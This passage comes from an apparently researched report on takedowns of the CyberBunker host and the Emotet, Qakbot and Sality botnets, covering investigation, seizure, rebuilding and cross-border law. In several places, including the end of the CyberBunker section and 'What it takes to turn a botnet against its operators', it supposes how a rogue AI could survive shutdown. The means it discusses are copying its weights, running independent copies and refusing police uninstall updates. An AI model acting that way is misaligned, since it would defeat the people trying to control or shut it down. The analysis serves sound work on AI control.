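A commenter on the Krebs on Security article asked why the authorities had waited for years if the host was so dangerous, when they could simply have cut its cables. He concluded, without evidence, that they cared only about unpaid taxes. Another reader replied that investigators wait until they have a case they know they can win. That fits Brauer's account better, so the five years were the time it took to prepare an unprecedented prosecution. Nobody tried to find out how fast police could have disabled the servers if that had been their only aim.

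### What an outsider could have seen

The operators were notorious long before the raid. According to Krebs, Xennt and his associate Sven Kamphuis were involved in large denial-of-service attacks on the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus at about the time the operators were settling into the German bunker. In 2015 an Irish newspaper compared Xennt to a James Bond villain and reported that he was often seen with a well-known drug trafficker.

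It was harder to recognise the host from technical data alone. Kopp and colleagues tested this after the fact by looking up the IP addresses that three drug shops named in the German indictment had used, which led them to one block of addresses. Spamhaus's archived records led them to two more, for a total of about 2,300 addresses.

They then checked whether the usual warning sign, frequent changes of upstream provider, would have exposed the network. Five collection points around the world had stored routing tables, which record the paths between networks, every eight hours from June 2013 to September 2019. The three blocks kept the same upstream networks throughout, so a detector that looks for hosts being dropped by one provider after another would have missed CyberBunker.

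The court's findings suggest why. Xennt's staff ignored almost all complaints, but they removed the occasional customer when a complaint threatened their connection. A host that keeps its upstream provider satisfied enough does not need to change it. This connection is an inference, since Kopp and colleagues did not give this explanation and the judges were not discussing routing, but the two accounts fit together well.

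The researchers also used weekly lookups of about 200 million domain names from 2016 to 2019, and found 1,159 names that had pointed to 207 of the bunker's addresses. Eighteen of these addresses held nearly 70% of the names, and one held 372. They recovered old copies of the home pages for 468 of the names and sorted them by hand. The largest group was 152 blogs, many with automatically generated text meant to attract visitors. Another 112 names were parked, meaning registered but left empty, and 77 fitted no category. Only 33 pages offered drugs.

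This looks mild compared with the court's findings, mainly because a survey of domain names misses darknet markets, which do not have ordinary domain names. Investigators who examined the seized servers told DW in 2020 that they had not yet found anything unrelated to crime.

Kopp and colleagues studied the traffic using samples from a very large internet provider and an internet exchange, a place where networks hand traffic to one another. The samples covered the six weeks from 17 June to 29 July 2019, while police were preparing the raid. They totalled 18.9 terabytes, which the paper gives as an average of 4.5 megabits per second, but that volume over six weeks is about 42 megabits per second. Either rate would fit through a household fibre connection, though the samples did not capture all the traffic.

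About 68% of the traffic was outgoing. Some of it came from a scan of over 22 million addresses for routers with a weakness in their remote login. The outgoing share, the scan and the unusual packet sizes made the bunker's traffic look odd to anyone who examined it. But the researchers knew which addresses to examine, and they left open whether the same signs would identify other hosts.

### The raid

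On 26 September 2019, more than 600 officers raided the site, including members of the GSG 9, the German federal police's elite tactical unit. According to DW, they had to get past a fence, surveillance cameras and the iron doors of a building that went five floors underground. The authorities said they had caught the suspects outside the bunker, and the documentary's makers heard that police had lured Xennt and his crew out beforehand.

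This probably mattered more for preserving evidence than for the officers' safety. Several members of the group lived on the site, and some had already helped destroy a disk that police wanted. With nobody at the machines, the group could not destroy more evidence.

Police detained 13 people aged 20 to 59, and seven of them went into custody. According to the judges, police entered and searched the site that same day. The mayor was at a meeting in a neighbouring town when he learned from a WhatsApp message that there were police vans and helicopters at the bunker. The raid had already happened by the time he got back.

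First reports said police seized 200 servers. Rhein-Zeitung's *Alte Anlage in Traben-Trarbach*, published seven years later, mentions 650 officers and "hundreds" of servers. During the trial, DW also reported hundreds of physical and virtual servers. The BGH ruling refers to a list of the seized equipment but gives no total, so there is no firm final count. Prosecutors said the data came to more than two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. An early report that police had also seized $41 million probably mistook Wall Street Market's €41 million turnover for seized money.

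Johannes Kunz, the regional police chief, said his officers had broken through the data centre's digital protections as well as its physical ones. Examining the contents took far longer than the raid and was still going on when the trial opened in October 2020.

### The verdicts

Eight people stood trial in Trier: four Dutch citizens, three Germans and a Bulgarian. On 13 December 2021 the court convicted all of them of participating as members in a criminal organisation. It did not convict them of founding one, because it held that Xennt had done so in the Netherlands before the period covered by the charges. The BGH gives Xennt's sentence as five years and nine months, although DW reported five years and six months at the time. Six others received sentences ranging from two years and four months to four years and three months, and a former employee received a suspended one-year sentence.

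The court acquitted them of aiding some 249,000 crimes committed through the servers, the charge that had drawn most attention. Under German law, aiding a crime requires two kinds of intent. The person must intend to help and must also know, or at least accept, the essential features of the crime. Law professor Christoph Safferling named his 2023 note on the case after this double intent (*Doppelter Gehilfenvorsatz bei Bereitstellen von IT-Infrastruktur für Betreiber illegaler Handelsplattformen im Internet*).

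These charges failed because, at the time of the crimes, the operators knew only that customers were probably committing some kind of crime. The last Cannabis Road sale in the charges took place on 24 August 2014, two days before Xennt learned what the site was. The last sale on the two synthetic-drug sites took place on 23 October 2017, and the court could not rule out that he and his manager first read the police enquiry about those sites a week later. Six of the defendants learned of Wall Street Market only after the server seizure of May 2019.

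Both sides appealed, and on 12 September 2023 the BGH left the convictions and the acquittals standing. It refused to relax the intent requirement for internet crime, which it regarded as a matter for parliament. Parliament had created a separate offence of operating criminal trading platforms online in October 2021, too late for this case. The judges also rejected the defence that the law shields hosts from liability for customers' data, because that protection covers only neutral storage and the group had also sold concealment from the authorities.

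The convictions stood because the group had agreed in advance to keep hosting customers even after learning of specific crimes. That agreement was enough to make it a criminal organisation, even though prosecutors could not prove that any defendant had taken part in any of the charged crimes with the necessary intent.

The BGH rejected the Trier court's calculation that 83.86% of customers used their servers for crime. The Trier court had taken the share of servers with illegal content on the day of the raid, treated it as a share of customers, and assumed that it had held for six years. The BGH called this method unsound, but accepted that most of the rented space had served criminal purposes throughout that period.

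The ruling lets German prosecutors charge a bulletproof host without proving that its staff knew about each customer's crimes, which could shorten future investigations. But the offence requires an organisation of more than two people, so it would not cover an AI that ran servers by itself or with one human helper.

The acquittals did not bring any servers back online. The Trier court had refused to confiscate much of the equipment, partly because it could not link particular machines to particular crimes or establish who owned them. The BGH held that everything used to run the data centre was an instrument of the crime of running the organisation, and sent the confiscation question back to the Trier court. By then police had held the machines for four years.

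### What the raid left behind

Police had taken the computers and at least two domain names from Xennt's group, but not its IP addresses. The group sold the addresses to a Dutch company, Legaco, to pay for its lawyers. Legaco then let researchers at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, receive all traffic to the addresses for two weeks. The researchers directed it to honeypots, decoy servers that record whatever contacts them.

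Lalji and Ullrich (2020), in *Analysis of the Remnants of a Bullet Proof Hosting Provider*, reported about 2 megabits per second of incoming traffic. Requests that appeared to be from infected computers asking for instructions came from more than 7,000 addresses and included nearly 2,000 different computer names. One computer sent its request every 90 seconds. The researchers also recorded visits to fake login pages for Apple, PayPal and the Royal Bank of Canada. Much of the remaining traffic was less informative. For example, an advertising network that had used the bunker still received requests, but most came from a search engine's crawler.

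The traffic shows that infected machines kept trying to connect to a server that police had removed. It does not show that the service was still running, since only the researchers responded. Karim Lalji, the lead researcher, told Dark Reading for *Cybercrime Infrastructure Never Really Dies* that he was astonished to see so much activity almost nine months after the raid. In the abstract of his longer paper, *Real-Time Honeypot Forensic Investigation on a German Organized Crime Network*, Lalji notes that the address space survived the seizure of most of the group's assets. If the group had sold it to another criminal, the buyer could have tried to take over the computers that were still requesting instructions.

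The raid shut down the host, but little is known about where its customers went, so the case doesn't show how much of their activity moved elsewhere. Police had shut Wall Street Market and Cannabis Road before the raid, and Fraudsters, another customer, had left voluntarily in 2017. The traffic Lalji studied suggests that some other customers abandoned their automated systems without redirecting them, though they may have started new ones elsewhere.

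The host does not seem to have returned. After the raid, someone put a banner on the advertising network's website that read "Seized Back By the Government of Cyberbunker", but the servers behind the old addresses were gone. If the courts counted Xennt's time in custody from the day of the raid, his sentence ended by the middle of 2025, so prison would no longer stop him from trying again.

He would need a different bunker, because the state of Rhineland-Palatinate has owned the site since September 2023. In April 2026 the state was still planning to sell it. The 54 interested buyers mostly wanted it for commercial IT, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Besondere Immobilie* (2026). The site was still unsold in September.

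### What the walls were worth

Police got into the bunker, and nothing in the accounts suggests that it delayed them for more than hours. But they needed 600 officers and, if the documentary is right, had to arrange for the crew to be away. A bunker with its crew inside and its doors shut would have been harder to enter, and this case doesn't show how long police would have needed to get in.

Even then, the service would have depended on an outside internet connection. The operators could store water and generate their own electricity, but they had no substitute for their upstream provider, the one party whose complaints they took seriously. Police could have taken the host offline without entering the site, but they would have lost the advantage of surprise and probably much of the evidence.

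Finding the site probably did not take most of the five years. The German government had sold it to Xennt's foundation, a local company advertised server space in it, and the mayor had toured it. Investigators did have to connect the building to the CyberBunker servers, and no account gives the date they did so. But most of the known obstacles involved gathering proof.

To establish that the defendants knew about the crimes, the judges relied mainly on the manager's confession, the host's own website and the contents of seized servers. The website had been public for years, and the confession came after the arrests. Some of the server data may have come from the seizure in May 2019, but most came from the raid. Police needed the earlier work to justify and plan the raid, but they obtained much of the evidence behind the convictions only during the raid or afterwards.

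An authority that wanted only to switch off a dangerous system might therefore need much less than the five years CyberBunker took, especially if the law did not require it to prove what the owner knew. The case also supports the optimists' assumption that a prepared owner cannot keep police out of a known building for long.

The pessimists can point out that the operators had almost five months' warning. When investigators seized the Wall Street Market servers in May 2019, the operators knew that police had reached their customers, but they stayed with their land, their homes and hundreds of machines. The people behind Fraudsters owned none of that and could move their forum to another host within a day. An AI that could copy its weights to other machines would be more like the forum than the host.

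## Can police seize a network spread over many countries? The Emotet and Qakbot cases

CyberBunker kept its machines at one address, but the operators of the Emotet botnet used several hundred servers around the world, partly so that the network would survive takedowns. Police took control of it on 26 January 2021, but ten months later criminals were rebuilding it. In August 2023 the FBI used much the same method against Qakbot, a similar but older botnet.

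### How Emotet was built

Emotet appeared in 2014 as malware that stole online banking details. It later became a loader, which installs other criminals' malware on the computers it infects. Victims received an email, often apparently from someone they knew, with a Word file attached. If they enabled macros, small programs stored inside a document, the file downloaded Emotet. The operators then sold access to the computer to customers, who installed programs such as TrickBot, financial malware with its own botnet, and Ryuk, a form of ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay.

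Computers infected with Emotet reported to a first tier of command-and-control servers, which passed their messages up through higher tiers to the operators. Many first-tier servers were themselves victims' computers. According to *Emotet Redux* (2022), by Lumen's research group Black Lotus Labs, the operators turned some infected computers into relays by opening a port on the owner's router. These relays made up as much as 80% of the command-and-control servers that the group reported in 2019, when it tracked more than 300 in a month. Seizing one relay would have disabled one victim's computer and left the others running.

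Other servers delivered the malware itself. Most were hijacked websites whose owners seemed unaware of it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. The operators also ran Emotet as three separate networks, which researchers called epochs. Each had its own victims, servers and encryption keys, and a computer in one could not communicate with the others, two Dutch investigators told the IT magazine Computable.

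Emotet's network was cheap to run. The National Crime Agency's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021) reports that British investigators saw $10.5 million move through the group's accounts on one virtual currency platform in two years. They also found that the group spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure over the same period. The $10.5 million was not all profit, but a group handling that much money could afford to replace the servers it rented.

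The weak point was at the top. Dutch police found that the whole network depended on three main servers.

### Mapping the network

Dutch police opened their Emotet investigation in July 2019 after a warning from American authorities. They already had wiretaps on some of the command-and-control servers from earlier international work, and they followed the traffic from one server to the next. They also worked with Cryptolaemus, a group of security specialists who published their findings about Emotet on a website and on Twitter. Under confidentiality agreements, police told the specialists what they saw in the network traffic, and the specialists explained what the latest versions of the malware did. Security companies helped by deliberately infecting decoy computers and reverse-engineering the malware.

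By April 2020, police understood Emotet's infrastructure very well but could do little about it, because the servers that mattered most to them were in Russia. They could see which companies Emotet had infected, often some time before a ransomware group moved in. Warning a company might alert the criminals, but keeping quiet to learn more about them would mean the company lost its data. Police chose to warn companies as fast as possible through covert channels. They also passed details of the threat to Interpol, at first monthly and later every two weeks.

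In September 2020 Emotet's operators moved two of their three main servers from Russia to the Netherlands. Computable calls this their crucial mistake. A Dutch law in force since 2019 lets police hack into criminals' computers under strict conditions, but only on Dutch territory. Dozens of police experts helped break into the two servers, working at night when the operators were less active. From inside, they watched how the operators started new campaigns, stole passwords and managed the other servers.

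Dutch police spent about nine months mapping the network, about five months watching servers they could not enter, and about four months inside them. The second phase might have lasted much longer if the operators had not moved their servers.

The Emotet takedown took between eighteen months and more than three years to prepare, depending on whose investigation one counts. The FBI's took more than three years and began with a North Carolina school district whose network Emotet disabled for about two weeks in 2017. The German federal police, the BKA, had been investigating since August 2018, about two years and five months, according to BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021). The National Crime Agency had worked on the case for nearly two years and the Dutch for eighteen months. Europol said the whole operation, led by Germany and the Netherlands,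 took more than two years, the Belgian broadcaster BRF reported.

The German and Dutch figures matter most because those two forces led the operation that disabled the network. Both are much shorter than the five years the CyberBunker investigation took, even though Emotet was spread over far more places. Investigators could disable the network before finishing a criminal case against its operators. Dutch police told Computable that the search for the people behind the botnet could begin once it was gone.

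### The takeover

Disabling the command servers one by one would have given the operators time to switch to others. James Shank of the security company Team Cymru told the journalist Aaron Schaffer that police had to take all of the servers, about a hundred, "to zero" together and keep them there. Team Cymru helped police track the servers and recruited network operators to help disable them.

On 26 January 2021, police took control of Emotet, a botnet spread over many countries. They first shut the operators out of the main servers. Infected computers regularly checked those servers for a newer version of Emotet and installed whatever they found, so police put their own version there. It replaced the old one and contacted only servers that police controlled. Police could then take the old infrastructure offline without losing contact with the infected computers.

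Accounts differ on who did which part. According to Privacy-Web's *Internationale politieoperatie LadyBird*, which reproduces the Dutch authorities' statement, the update was on the Dutch servers. The BKA claimed that it arranged the quarantine and that police in Ukraine took control of the infrastructure from one of the suspected operators. An FBI affidavit credits only "a trusted foreign law enforcement partner". The Dutch investigators told Computable that they built the new control servers together with Germany, which would reconcile most of these accounts.

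The same day, German police seized 17 servers in Germany, and authorities in the Netherlands, Lithuania and Ukraine seized more at Germany's request. The National Crime Agency counted at least 700 servers taken down worldwide. *In 2021, cyberpolice conducted 9 international operations to expose hacker groups* (2022), from Ukraine's Ministry of Internal Affairs, mentions only "more than 90". The two agencies probably counted different parts of the network, since Emotet used hijacked websites and victims' computers as well as rented servers.

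Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), a joint announcement with Europol, lists eight states that took part: the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine. The US Department of Justice also lists Sweden. But the FBI notified authorities in more than 50 countries that companies there were hosting hundreds of addresses Emotet had compromised. The takedown could succeed before most of these countries did anything, because servers elsewhere controlled the machines on their territory.

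Police also found the operators' backups on some of the servers. The group could have used these to restore its systems fairly quickly on new machines, and Dutch police hoped that seizing them would make a rebuild much harder. The police could not know whether the operators had other copies.

### The uninstaller

The file that police sent was a modified copy of Emotet, set to disable itself after 25 April according to the computer's clock. Hasherezade and Jérôme Segura of the security company Malwarebytes published an analysis of it within days (Hasherezade and Segura, 2021). Before the deadline, it behaved much like ordinary Emotet, except that it reported to police servers. After the deadline, it deleted the entries that made Windows start Emotet and then closed. It also tried to move its own file to a temporary folder, but this failed. The first researcher to find the date misread it as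 25 March because the code numbered months from zero.

That gave police 89 days. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that the BKA wanted the time to identify infected computers, secure evidence and let owners clean their systems properly. Uninstalling Emotet immediately would have protected owners from it just as well, but would have erased the sign that something else might be wrong with their computers.

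It is uncertain how many computers the police cleaned. The FBI estimated that about 1.6 million had been infected, and SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* (2021) puts the number that removed the malware at roughly one million. But in mid-April the BKA reported only that "more than 50,000" systems were contacting the police servers. The FBI counted the addresses that police had seen over nine and a half months, including computers whose owners had long since removed Emotet. The BKA's figure is close to the 40,000 infected computers that Black Lotus Labs had seen active on an average day in 2019, so it may be the better estimate of how many remained to be cleaned.

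Even that figure may be too high. Police would know how many computers had fetched the file, but the uninstaller may not have run on all of them, according to Segura in Duo's *Law Enforcement Update Kills Emotet on Infected Devices*.

The US Department of Justice said the uninstaller did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed. ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* (2021) notes that, on the day of the announcement, a well-known malware researcher warned that TrickBot and Qakbot infections were still active and often led to ransomware. A company could therefore still lose its files after Emotet was removed from its computers.

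### Emotet's return

When police took down part of Emotet, security researcher Costin Raiu called the operation possibly the most important botnet takedown in years, but he thought the operators might return under the same name or join another group if police had not caught them all (The Record's *Global operation takes down part of Emotet*).

At about 9:26 p.m. UTC on 14 November 2021, researchers at the German security company G Data saw computers infected with TrickBot trying to download a file that their systems identified as Emotet. The detection came 292 days after the takeover and 203 days after the mass uninstall, and *Operation Reacharound* (Paganini, 2021) reported it the next day.

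The mass uninstall had left Emotet's operators with few or no infected computers. They got new ones through TrickBot, a botnet that had spread through Emotet for years and now installed Emotet on computers it already controlled. Emotet may have originally infected some of these computers with TrickBot, which remained after police removed Emotet, but nobody has measured how many.

A spokesperson for Cryptolaemus said the group had known Emotet could return this way, because the two gangs had done it before. At first the new network was small and sent no spam, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). It is less clear who ordered the rebuild, but *Keeping Up with the Emotets* (Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) notes that many people believe members of Conti, a ransomware gang, pushed for it. The paper adds that other loaders,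 such as BazarLoader and IcedID, had taken Emotet's place in the market while it was gone.

The control servers came back quickly, but infected computers did not appear in large numbers until mid-January 2022. By early March, Black Lotus Labs had counted about 130,000 infected computers in 179 countries since November, and about 200 command-and-control servers. The infected computers amounted to about 8% of the FBI's 1.6 million, although the group had watched for less than half as long. The network then shrank abruptly to 2,855 infected computers and 36 first-tier servers before growing again. Black Lotus Labs had blocked traffic to some of the servers, but it did not say whether this caused the drop. Bitsight's *Emotet Botnet Rises Again* later counted 339 first-tier servers in 47 countries, as many as before the takedown, though Emotet had far fewer victims.

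The operators had also learned from the takedown, or at least from being watched. WeLiveSecurity (2023), security company ESET's research blog, describes new encryption and code that was harder to analyse. Two new modules collected details such as a computer's processor, memory and running programs, mainly to tell real victims from researchers' decoys. Decoys had been one of the investigators' main sources, so a second investigation would probably have been harder.

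ESET's evidence suggests that a change to Microsoft Office finally hurt Emotet. In July 2022 Microsoft began to block macros in documents from the internet. Emotet infections fell sharply, and ESET saw no significant activity that summer. In November the operators resumed, sending hundreds of thousands of emails a day, according to ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus*, and again distributing other groups' malware. But in March 2023 they tried three small campaigns in quick succession, each with a different trick, including one that relied on the macros Microsoft had already blocked.

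Both remaining Emotet epochs became inactive at the beginning of April 2023 and were still inactive that July. ESET thought the operators had most probably failed to find another effective way to infect computers. It could not confirm rumours that they had sold the botnet in January 2023. However, it noticed that a new version logged its own steps, as if someone who did not fully understand the code were trying to learn what it did.

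Emotet had also stopped for months without police action, for example in the summer of 2019, so a quiet period alone proves little. The ten-month gap after the takedown was longer than the pauses of 2019 and 2022, and police had clearly caused it. But police had only disabled the existing network, and it was Microsoft that blocked the method its operators used to rebuild it.

### Qakbot

Qakbot was one of the programs that Emotet installed, and the Emotet uninstaller did not remove it. Like Emotet, it began as a tool for bank theft, in about 2007, and later became a loader. In the first half of 2023 it accounted for nearly a third of the loader infections that the security company Reliaquest observed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, ransomware groups such as Conti, REvil and Black Basta used it to get into victims'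 networks. Investigators found that its administrators had received a share of about $58 million in ransoms between October 2021 and April 2023.

The FBI first gained access to an online panel that the criminals used to monitor and control the Qakbot botnet, according to Don Alway, who headed the bureau's Los Angeles office (Krebs on Security, 2023). Investigators found more than 700,000 computers on the panel that Qakbot had infected in the past year, about 200,000 of them in the United States. Officials did not explain how they got in.

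On 21 August 2023, an FBI agent filed an affidavit under seal to support a warrant, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) later published. On 25 August, the FBI began to redirect the botnet's traffic through its own servers. When an infected computer requested instructions, the FBI's servers sent it a command to download a file that removed Qakbot and cut the computer's link to the botnet. Unlike in the Emotet case, there was no waiting period.

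The FBI announced the operation on 29 August, four days after the uninstaller began running. By then, authorities in the United States, France, Germany, Latvia, the Netherlands, Romania and the United Kingdom had seized more than 50 servers and $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, and had found more than 6.5 million stolen passwords and other login details. The announcements do not include the date the investigation began, so the lead time cannot be calculated from them. The four days do not include the time the FBI needed to get into the panel.

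It is unclear how many computers the FBI cleaned of Qakbot. It had identified 700,000 infections, but Krebs on Security wrote of removals from "tens of thousands" of computers, and one reader pointed out the difference. As with Emotet, the 700,000 figure covers a long period, and the smaller one may be closer to the number of computers that were still connected.

The FBI became more willing to act directly after Emotet. In January 2021, its affidavit specified that foreign officers, not FBI agents, had replaced the Emotet file on a server abroad. That April, the FBI deleted hundreds of web shells (hidden programs that let intruders control a server) from Microsoft Exchange mail servers without asking the owners. In May 2023, it removed Snake, malware linked to Russian intelligence, from computers around the world. With Qakbot, the FBI itself sent the uninstall command to computers in the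 United States and elsewhere.

The warrant limited the FBI to what the Qakbot criminals had installed, and the FBI did not look at or change the owners' own files. Other malware therefore stayed on the computers, as it had in the Emotet case. *Qakbot Botnet Disruption* (2023), by Shadowserver, a non-profit that helps notify victims, warned that a cleaned computer might still belong to another botnet.

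Qakbot came back sooner than Emotet. Microsoft reported a new campaign that began on 11 December 2023, 108 days after the FBI began its takedown. It was small, aimed at the hospitality industry, and delivered a new version of the malware. In May 2025, the US Department of Justice unsealed an indictment of Rustam Gallyamov, of Moscow, whom it accuses of leading the group behind Qakbot. Prosecutors allege that he and his associates kept attacking companies after the takedown with methods that did not need a botnet, such as flooding employees' inboxes with spam and then tricking them into granting access to the company's systems.

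If the allegations are true, measuring only how long Qakbot was down would miss much of what its operators did next. They lost their 700,000 computers but kept their skills and their ties to ransomware groups.

### Who was arrested

Accounts conflict on whether police arrested anyone in Ukraine over Emotet. Ukrainian police searched properties in and around Kharkiv and seized computers, bank cards and money. They said they had identified two Ukrainians who kept Emotet's infrastructure running and that "measures are being taken to detain them", according to Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian cyberpolice dismantles international hacking scheme*. Schaffer, citing Wired, reported that police had arrested both, and Boyarchuk and colleagues also write that Ukraine apprehended two people. But the Dutch investigators told Computable that nobody had been arrested yet, and a year later Ukraine's Ministry of Internal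 Affairs said only that police had identified the two.

The two people police may have arrested kept the servers running. Dutch prosecutors described a Russian-speaking organisation run from eastern Europe (Claims Journal, 2021). Its other members evidently remained free, because someone with Emotet's code and the right contacts rebuilt the botnet within the year.

In the Qakbot case, the Department of Justice declined to say whether police had questioned or arrested anyone. A reader of Krebs on Security guessed that the operators, if still free, might start again with almost $9 million less.

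### What it takes to turn a botnet against its operators

In both operations, police went beyond sinkholing and sent commands to the infected computers in the operator's place. To do that, they needed access to the servers that controlled those computers.

Emotet's software used encryption to check the messages that infected computers received, so someone who merely redirected their traffic probably could not have sent them a working command. Police got around this by taking over the real servers, along with whatever the operators had stored there. In the Emotet case, they could do so only after the operators moved those servers to a country whose police were already watching them. The Dutch police were able to use this mistake because they had mapped the network well, but their mapping did not cause it. Newman (2021), in *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, also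 attributes the access to foreign agencies acting on servers in their own territory.

The takedown also depended on the infected computers installing whatever file they found in the right place. They worked this way because Emotet's operators needed to update hundreds of thousands of machines without attending to each one, and it made it possible to remove the botnet in one action.

Shank explained that police had to take down all the servers at once, and they had to prepare without the operators noticing. Because of this secrecy, Emotet kept infecting computers and letting ransomware groups into them during the four months that Dutch officers were inside its servers. The officers could warn some victims, but they could not protect everyone without revealing themselves.

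Emotet gives only limited support to the idea that an AI would survive by splitting into separate cells. Its three epochs were somewhat like cells, with separate victims, servers and keys, yet police disabled all of them together. But one group ran all three, so investigating that group could expose them all. These cases do not show that police could do the same to cells with no common operator.

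If one copy of a rogue AI sent orders or new versions of the software to the others, police who seized its server might be able to use it to disable the network, as they did with Emotet. But if each copy held its own weights and made its own decisions, seizing one would not give police control of the rest. A copy might also inspect a suspicious update and refuse to install it, which Emotet's software could not do.

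Both operations left other malware on the cleaned computers, and Emotet was later rebuilt through one such program, TrickBot. For a network of AI copies, the equivalent would be a second way into the same machines that the uninstaller did not remove. Most of the operators also stayed free and still knew how to build a botnet. Every surviving copy of an AI's weights would contain that knowledge.

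## How much depends on cooperation between states?

Eight states were enough to take the Emotet botnet from its operators, who used compromised addresses in more than 50 countries. How many states must cooperate depends mostly on where a network's controlling servers are. Police have had much less success when those servers, or the people who run them, are in a state that refuses to help.

### Putting a joint operation together

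A police force generally has no powers outside its own country. If Dutch investigators trace a server to Lithuania, Lithuanian authorities have to seize it under Lithuanian law. The traditional way to ask them is a request for mutual legal assistance, which one state's justice authorities send to another's, usually under a treaty. Wilde and Landi (2024) interviewed dozens of officials, lawyers and security specialists for *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Criminals can rent a replacement server in minutes, but Wilde and Landi report that arrest and extradition usually involve delays of months, if not years, even where a treaty exists.

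European Union states have quicker tools. Under a European Investigation Order, a judge or prosecutor in one member state can require another state to gather evidence, within fixed deadlines and with few grounds for refusal. Two or more states can also form a joint investigation team to work on one case for a set period. Its members can share evidence directly instead of sending a request for each item.

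In this work, the EU agency Europol helps police forces and its counterpart Eurojust helps prosecutors and judges, but neither can arrest a suspect or seize a server on its own authority. Before a week of raids in June 2026, Eurojust brought the national authorities together to plan them, and during the raids it ran a channel for legal follow-up, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). Europol passed information between the police forces over its secure message system, checked whether suspects and servers in one country's case also appeared in another's, and traced cryptocurrency. For a similar operation in November 2025, more than 100 officers from eight countries worked at a command post in Europol's headquarters, according to a Europol statement reprinted in Piracy Monitor's *Operation Endgame*.

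Cooperation can involve many more agencies than states. Eurojust lists sixteen police forces, prosecutors and other judicial authorities from eight states that took part in the operation against Emotet, and each had its own law to follow.

Police agree on a common action day because operators who see one server disappear will move the rest. Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet with no central server, gave its operator access to as many as a million computers at its peak. Europol had helped police remove pieces of it in various countries since 2017, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). The partners held weekly calls in the final weeks, and on 31 August 2026 they redirected the infected computers' traffic to a sinkhole, which cut off the operator's command channel. Only Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and the United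 States took part. The takedown shows that police can disable a botnet with no central server, but it took nine years. It also relied on blocking an operator's orders to the infected computers, and independent AI copies would have no such operator.

Private companies took part in the Sality operation too, as they do in most takedowns, because they often see the malicious traffic first. Some also go to court themselves. Microsoft has argued in civil cases that criminals infringe its intellectual property and damage its brand, and courts can then order internet providers to cut the criminals off. In May 2025 it brought such a case over 2,300 domains linked to LummaC2, a program that steals passwords. The American government had seized two LummaC2 domains on 19 May, and when the administrators announced three replacements the next day, it seized those a day later (US Department of Justice, 2025).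 American courts could evidently reach all five domains, so the government did not have to wait for another state.

Companies have reasons to hold back. Wilde and Landi found that few firms except the largest can afford to pursue criminals for long, and that company lawyers worry about who pays if a hasty fix breaks something. Most company representatives they interviewed described the police as a "black box" that took their tips and seldom told them what came of them.

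Warning victims doesn't require police powers, so it can reach much further than a raid. In 2025, Shadowserver, the non-profit that helped after the Qakbot takedown, sent alerts about another password stealer to response teams in 175 countries and to more than 10,000 network owners, CyberScoop reported.

### Changing computers in another country

Police need a state's help to seize a server located there. But an uninstaller can reach computers in a hundred states at once, and police cannot realistically ask every state for permission first.

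Until 2016, American law made it hard to search computers across jurisdictions even inside the United States. A judge could, with few exceptions, authorise searches only within his or her own district. In 2015 the FBI seized a server in North Carolina that hosted a website distributing sexual images of children. It kept the site running for two weeks and sent software to more than 1,300 visitors' computers to identify them. Some defendants later argued successfully that the warrant did not cover computers in other districts. In 2016 the government obtained a change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. One warrant can now cover any number of computers if criminals have hidden their location by technical means, or if the victims are in five or more judicial districts. An AI that hijacked home computers across the United States would probably meet the second condition as easily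 as a botnet does.

Britain and France widened police hacking powers in 2016, Germany in 2017 and 2021, and the Netherlands in 2019, with the law its police used against Emotet. This legislation determines what officers may do under domestic law, but not whether another state has to accept the result.

In the Emotet case, police could say that they had acted only within their own borders, because each force had entered servers in its own territory and American warrants covered the computers in the United States. But their code also ran on computers in countries that had taken no part. The FBI went further with Qakbot, using its own servers to send the uninstall command to computers abroad.

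The main objection is that these operations may violate other states' sovereignty. Wilde and Landi quote a legal scholar who pointed out that police who do not know where a computer is cannot notify its government or ask for consent. This applies more to people using anonymising software than to botnets, because police servers record the address of every infected computer that contacts them, and an address usually reveals the country. Police could notify dozens of governments beforehand, but that would risk a leak. Wilde and Landi add that states broadly agree both that hacking across borders can violate sovereignty and that there are often good reasons for it. If governments remain silent about such operations, the practice may eventually become customary international law.

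Other critics worry about the owners of the computers, who usually learn of the operation only afterwards. Nobody outside the police has to check the software in advance, and it is unclear who would pay for damage. Before the FBI deleted web shells from Microsoft Exchange servers in 2021, an outside expert did check that its method would not disturb the servers' normal work. One critic argued that such operations "stretch the concept of criminal warrants beyond recognition", because a warrant traditionally serves an investigation and these operations may never lead to a trial. Some scholars also doubt that a change to the procedural rules, without a new law from Congress, would survive a serious court challenge.

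This objection would be stronger for an AI. The FBI could promise Qakbot's victims that it would remove only what criminals had put on their computers, and no owner wanted Qakbot. Some owners might want to keep the AI, and police who deleted it against their wishes could not call those owners victims.

### Who takes part, and where the machines are

Wilde and Landi list eleven major Western takedowns between 2011 and April 2024. American authorities led seven of them. Britain led the operation against the ransomware group LockBit, and Germany led the one against Nemesis Market, a darknet market. A coalition took down Emotet, and Europol coordinated the action against LabHost, a service for making fake login pages. Wilde and Landi mention no foreign partner for five of the American operations. The FBI was mostly removing malware from computers in the United States, which required only an American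 judge's approval.

The paper's list is a selection of illustrative Western cases, so it can't show how often other states carry out takedowns. Its summary of Emotet also names six states but leaves out Lithuania and Ukraine, which makes the operation look more Western than it was.

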